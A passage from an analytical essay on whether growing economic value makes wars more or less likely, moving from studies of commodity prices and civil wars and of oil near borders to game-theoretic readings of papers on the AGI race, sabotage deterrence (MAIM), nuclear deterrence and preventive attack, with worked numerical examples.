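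Ciccone reanalyzed the same data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and argues that the result depends on how researchers combine the prices of different exports. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity by its share of the country's exports a few years earlier, so the weights changed over time, while Ciccone prefers fixed weights.

If a country's exports are half coffee and half cotton, an index with fixed weights rises by 41% when the price of coffee doubles. But if unrest has already driven farmers off their land and cut coffee to a tenth of exports, an index with changing weights rises by only 7%. If the unrest later became a civil war, the data would show the war following a small price rise instead of a large one, because the unrest had changed the weights.

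Using fixed weights, Ciccone finds that higher farm prices make civil wars less likely to start. The table shows the effect of a typical large three-year price rise (about 20% in the global sample).

| Countries and years | Fall in the yearly risk of a new civil war | Fall relative to the usual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 118 countries, 1957–2007 | 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points | About 30% |
| 118 countries, 1980–2007 | 0.8 to 1 percentage points | About 40% |
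| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1980–2007 | 1.6 percentage points | About 60% |

These effects are large, but the evidence for them is only moderately strong. If prices had no effect, the global result for the whole period would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and most of the other results would do so between 5% and 10% of the time. When Ciccone measures prices by each country's main farm export alone, the global effect over the whole period is no longer statistically significant. The prices of minerals, oil and gas mostly have no significant effect on the start of civil wars, perhaps because Ciccone combines minerals that are easy to seize with those that are not. The study therefore supports the idea that higher earnings keep people from fighting, but adds little support for the idea that a bigger prize attracts them.

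A change in price is also different from a lasting change in wealth. Ciccone compares each country with itself over time and allows for a steady trend, which removes any effect of being permanently rich or poor and leaves only the effect of a few good or bad years. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a temporary slump can start a war but permanent poverty makes no difference, so the price studies could all be right even if lasting wealth has no net effect on conflict.

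### Oil near a border

Rebels give up wages to fight in a way that states do not, so wars between states need separate evidence. *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) measured how far oilfields lie from the borders between pairs of countries and compared this with conflicts since the Second World War. Conflict was more likely when at least one country had oil, and when the oil was close to the border. When both had oil, the risk was higher if one country's fields lay closer to the border than the other's.

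The results on location support the view that a prize causes wars when someone can seize it with acceptable losses. Oil makes a country more worth attacking, but a field with a given amount of oil is worth about the same whether it lies 10 kilometres from the border or 500. Distance affects how easily an invader can reach and hold the field, and therefore the odds of winning, the winner's share and the losses from the war.

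The onshore and offshore oil results suggest the same thing about civil wars. An invader may capture little of a country's future wealth, however large the total, if it consists mainly of skilled people, trade and complicated supply chains. Growth would add more to what an invader could gain if that wealth is in mines, power stations or data centres that keep working under a new owner. This is an inference from oil, and nobody can yet observe what a much richer economy would contain.

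The study also covers conflict between states in general and does not separate out attacks by a declining state on a rising one. A country might attack a neighbour's oilfield because it expects an easy victory, without fearing what the neighbour will do later.

### From villagers to great powers

Not all of this evidence applies equally to great powers. How people treat percentages of a larger sum is a matter of human psychology, so that finding should apply to leaders too. But the largest lottery prize in these experiments was $346.50, and each participant decided alone. In a government, ministers, generals and advisers share the decision, and not all of them will bear the consequences. Someone who grows cautious when a few hundred dollars are at stake may be more or less cautious with a country's wealth.

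Civil wars involve real killing and much larger sums, but their economics differ from those of a war between great powers. A farmer who joins a rebellion gives up a harvest, whereas a great power pays its standing army in peace as well as in war, and its leaders would worry more about ruined cities and nuclear retaliation than about lost wages. The finding that high wages discourage rebellion is therefore weak evidence about whether prosperity would restrain a government. These differences matter less for the broader lesson that the effect of growth depends on who can seize the new wealth.

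None of these studies tests the most important assumption, which is how the damage from a war would change as the future became more valuable. The price studies do not measure this damage, and the laboratory experiments set it in advance. The studies also do not measure what a great power would keep after a failed attempt at dominance.

Experimenters could still test whether people respond to the two kinds of cost as the theory predicts. They could turn Slantchev's two-date example into a game and make the later prize steadily larger. The declining player should eventually attack if a fight has a fixed cost, but not if it costs a large enough fraction of whatever is at stake. The experiment could not show which kind of cost a real war would have, because that depends on the weapons of the time and on how much of the future's value an economy could recover by rebuilding.

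## What arguments about war over advanced AI assume

Much recent writing about AI and war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. Some writers expect that the first state to build AGI will dominate the others. Sceptics think nuclear weapons or slow adoption would prevent this. Each argument makes assumptions, often unstated, about what a state could gain and lose, and about whether those amounts would grow with V. These assumptions determine whether a more valuable future would change the conclusion.

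### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly spoil the training of an AI system or physically damage data centres. MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

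Suppose two states would each have half of the future's total value, V, if neither dominated. If one succeeded in dominating, it would get 95% and its rival 5%. If sabotaging the attempt works 60% of the time, the rival can expect 32% of V from trying it and 5% from doing nothing. If the rival also loses a fixed 10 units by attempting sabotage, the attempt is worthwhile once V passes about 37, so the threat of sabotage becomes more believable as V grows. If the rival values every unit of wealth equally and V is large, even an 80% chance of starting a war that destroys everything would not deter it, because a 20% chance of getting 32% is worth 6.4%, which is still more than 5%. A rival whose people could live well on 5% of an enormous total would accept much less risk.

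Growth also affects the bidder's incentives. Suppose successful sabotage destroys equipment worth 30 but otherwise leaves the two states equal. A bid then raises the bidder's expected share of V from 50% to 68% but loses it 18 on average, so bidding is worthwhile once V exceeds 100. When V is 10,000, the bidder can expect to gain 1,800 and lose 18. If the damage stays fixed, a richer future therefore encourages both bids and sabotage rather than a stable standoff.

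Deterrence would still work as V grows if a state whose bid failed also lost much of its later share. In this example, no bid is worthwhile, whatever the value of V, if sabotage leaves the bidder with less than 20% of the total. Mutual assured destruction meets that condition because a destroyed state keeps nothing. MAIM might not, because a state can rebuild a sabotaged data centre.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, responded to the proposal. A later essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could strike hard enough without nuclear weapons. In that case, the main danger of sabotage would be nuclear war, and the effect of growth would depend on whether the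 losses from such a war also grow with V.

### Why a larger economy may not bring conquest

Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and others. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy another country's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

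To escape this danger, a state would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block almost every weapon the enemy launched. A first strike would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The target could add decoys or hide weapons inside the attacker's own country. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by smugglers or underwater drones.

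Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, and is not sure what anyone could do about that. He also accepts that AGI might help a state seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that it might weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapted. But he expects the greater dangers to come from individuals and small groups with access to biological or chemical weapons. Attacking a rival state would do little to remove those dangers.

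If he is right, AGI could multiply V without giving either nuclear power much better odds of conquering the other. The leader might become far richer, but the follower would keep what it has and have little reason to attack first.

### Is nuclear loss fixed or proportional?

Nuclear deterrence does not prevent every conflict. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins. The side that cares more about the dispute can therefore prevail over a stronger opponent.

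Suppose a rich state holds 90% of V and considers conquering a nuclear-armed neighbour that holds the other 10%. The neighbour would lose everything by giving in, so it will accept almost any risk. The table shows the highest risk of a nuclear strike that the rich state should accept, even if it is sure of conquering its neighbour.

| V | If a strike costs the rich state a fixed 50 | If a strike destroys everything |
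|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10% |
| 250 | 50% | 10% |
| 500 | 100% | 10% |

Growth does not make the rich state more willing to risk a strike if the strike would destroy everything. But if the loss is fixed, the rich state should be willing to lose the cities for certain once V passes 500. Fearon's conclusion that a larger economy does not give a state much more power to conquer therefore holds as economies grow only if nuclear losses grow too.

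A limited strike does a roughly fixed amount of physical damage, since a bomb that destroys one city kills its people and ruins its buildings. But in Jones's model, people who were ten times as rich would value a year of life about 115 times as highly with a γ of 2, and about 14 times as highly with logarithmic utility. In both cases, the value of the lives lost would grow faster than wealth.

A nuclear war could also delay growth for decades or prevent it altogether, and both losses rise with V. So for leaders who value lives as their citizens do, the loss from nuclear war grows at least in proportion to V. The case where this loss is fixed fits a ruler who cares about future wealth but not about the people who would die in the cities, or one who expects to lose only a few military bases.

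### The chance of a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. The abstract of a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result.

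In the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark quotes the four variables in their analysis: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Such conflict could include harsh demands from a rival that has become stronger, which would lower the peace share. The size of the future is not one of the variables, but an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first.

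In this analysis, growth can affect the case for preventive war by shifting power, if AI enriches one state much more than the other. It can also affect the case if the cost of an attack stays fixed as economies grow.

These variables suggest one reason why a monopolist might be more likely to attack than its rival. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and leave the winner with 95% of the rest and the loser with 5%. A state with a monopoly on AGI has a 90% chance of winning, so attacking is worth about 69% of V to it. It attacks because it expects to hold only half of V once its rival catches up. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has a 40% chance of winning, so attacking is worth only 33%. If it sees a one-in-four chance that its rival will reduce it to 5%, and otherwise expects half, waiting is worth 39%, so it waits. The monopolist already knows that the technology works, whereas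 its rival would have to start a war over something that may never happen. Because all these amounts are fractions of V, both states make the same choices however large V is.

Fearon would dispute the 90%, since AGI gives no such odds against a state that can destroy the attacker's cities. The example also assumes that AGI gives the winner a lasting advantage. RAND calls an early lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing a "decisive economic advantage". Only this kind of lead, not a temporary head start, makes the prize convex. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as Clark explains, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

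The analysis also covers survival. Leaders might gamble on war if they think AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, and that they could prevent this without starting a general war. Future wealth hardly affects a choice between two risks of destruction, so reducing that wealth would not reassure them.

Clark reports a recommendation to spread out data centres and protect them better, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Suppose such measures cut the chance of success in the sabotage example from 60% to 5%. The rival then expects 7.25% of V from sabotage, compared with 5% from doing nothing. A one-in-three chance of total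 war is now enough to deter it at any V, whereas even an 80% chance was not enough before. If the rival instead risks only a fixed loss of 10, better protection only raises the value of V above which it gains from sabotage, from 37 to 444.

### Promises that growth makes cheaper to break

The United States might try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse a future lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after massive growth. A promise backed by a fixed penalty therefore becomes less believable as the gain from breaking it grows.

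Suppose breaking a promise would give the dominant state another 20% of V and cost it $1 trillion. If V is $4 trillion, the state would keep its word, because breaking it would gain only $0.8 trillion. If AI raises V to $400 trillion, breaking the promise would gain $80 trillion, and the penalty would be too small to deter it. A penalty of a quarter of V would deter the state in both cases, but someone would have to be able to impose it on a state that had become dominant.

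Damage to a state's reputation might also be too small a penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* questions whether American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries if the country seemed to benefit. A penalty that would restrain today's leaders also might not restrain a new government, or the same leaders after they gained more power, because either might want different things. This problem would remain even if the prize did not grow.

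The alternative is what the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it very difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival later. If the action makes such a threat impossible, V has no effect on the guarantee. If the dominant state could get around it by accepting a fixed loss, a larger V would again make cheating more attractive.

A rival may not need complete reassurance to hold off from attacking. It may doubt that AI can bring decisive superiority, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the rival faces a 12.5% chance of destruction if it waits. Reducing the chance that the United States would use its superiority this way to 20% would lower the total risk to 5%. A rival that cares only about survival, and that thinks attacking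 now carries an 8% risk of destruction, would switch from attacking to waiting, whatever the value of V.

### Multiplying the payoffs in a model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster pace that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war between great powers.

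If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline pace if it expects the other to choose it too.

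The next table uses illustrative payoffs and sets x at 0.3.

| Change | A | B | c | Gain from accelerating alone, before paying c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 20 | 12 | Coordination game |
| Everything grows tenfold | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 120 | Coordination game |
| Only the prizes grow tenfold | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 120 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Both prizes grow by 900 | 1,000 | 940 | 20 | 12 | Coordination game |

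If the harm and the prizes for first and second place all grow at the same rate, their growth does not affect whether restraint is stable. If the harm stays fixed while both prizes grow in proportion, restraint stops being stable once the prizes reach about 1.7 times their original size. But if both countries gain the same extra amount, the incentive to race does not change, because it depends on the gap between the two prizes. We therefore cannot infer anything about racing from a forecast that AI will create enormous wealth unless we also know how much of that wealth the second country would get.

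Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this is true only if c is large enough. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, so each needs a way to check what the other is doing.

In another version, the race continues until someone develops AGI, and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If A is 100, B is 40 and c is 5, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating alone brings a net gain of 7. But if a country earns 3 a round when both hold back and 2 when it accelerates, it should hold back. By accelerating, it would lose 1 in each of the nine rounds it can expect before AGI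 arrives, and that total loss of 9 is more than the gain of 7.

If all the payoffs grow tenfold, restraint still holds. But if AGI becomes more valuable and more dangerous while the returns from ordinary AI stay the same, restraint fails once A, B and c have grown by more than about 29%. This resembles Slantchev's two-date example, in which today's wealth is too small to compensate for a much larger loss later.

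Those countries choose one pace and stick to it. If each can respond to the other's choices, both can start slowly and switch permanently to the faster pace if either cheats by accelerating. With the same numbers, and a return of 2 a round when both accelerate, restraint lasts no matter how much A, B and c grow together, because a country that cheats gains only a brief advantage before both race and incur c. If A and B grow while c stays at 5, restraint fails once they have grown almost twelvefold. The threat of retaliation therefore makes restraint much less sensitive to growth, provided each country can detect cheating.

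Abraham and colleagues list a link between the cost and the reward as a possible extension of their model. Whether V matters could depend on such a link. A more capable AI might bring larger benefits and also do more damage if it escaped control, so c would grow with A. Damage to today's power grid or banks might not grow in the same way.

### A model in which both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), written for RAND, presents a bleaker model. Cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, but in Root's they make the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

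Multiplying every payoff by the same number would not turn mutual sabotage into cooperation, but it could make a fixed penalty too small to deter sabotage. Suppose a country gets 3 if both countries cooperate and 5 if it alone sabotages. Sabotage brings it an extra 2, so a fixed penalty of 2.5 would deter it. If the payoffs grow tenfold, sabotage brings an extra 20, and the same penalty would no longer deter it.

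Root finds that dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation. If sabotage led to ten rounds of rivalry, each with a 5% chance of destroying everything, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60%. The 5 from sabotage would then have an expected value of 2.99, slightly less than the 3 from cooperation. This reason to cooperate is equally strong in a rich world, because everything is at risk.

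### When two sides disagree about the prize

Governments may have very different ideas about how much AI will be worth. But if every gain and loss is a fraction of V, a government that expects the world to become ten times richer would make the same choice as one in the same position that expects it to become a thousand times richer.

If the cost of war is fixed, a government that expects a more valuable future is more willing to attack. In the example where war becomes worthwhile once V passes 200, a government that expects V to be 150 waits, while one that expects 1,000 attacks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On the fixed-cost argument alone, these doubts would make China less likely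 to attack than the United States would be in the same position. But people who doubt that superintelligence is coming may also doubt that its first owner would dominate, which would make them less worried about falling behind even if all costs were proportional.

Disagreement about V can also prevent a bargain. Suppose the declining side expects V to be 1,000, its rival expects 100, and war would cost the declining side a fixed 26. The rival calculates that war is worth 32% of V to the declining side and offers 35%, which it considers generous. The declining side calculates that war is worth 55.4% and attacks. If war instead destroyed 30% of everything, both would calculate that the declining side needs at least 40.6% to accept peace, despite disagreeing about V.

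The two sides could avoid this mistake without agreeing on V, as long as the rival knew what the declining side believed about it. Talks could help, and AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But a government that wants a better offer has a reason to exaggerate how much it expects from AI, so its rival may not believe what it says.

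In other cases, disagreement makes a settlement easier. If the declining side is the sceptic, it may value 30% of the future at 30, while its rival values the same share at 300. The rival could pay 50 today for that share, and both would think they had gained. Because the rival pays immediately, the declining side does not have to trust a promise about the future. It might regret the sale later, but by then it would be too weak to reverse it.

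Beliefs about AI can matter even when they are wrong. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Kreps, another contributor, thinks a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do could be the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, arguing that competitors in a fast race neglect safety.

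Clark describes a related dilemma about whether to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, since leaders who believe it may be more willing to attack. The danger depends on whether leaders believe that the first country to build AGI will rule the others, or only that AI will make every country rich.
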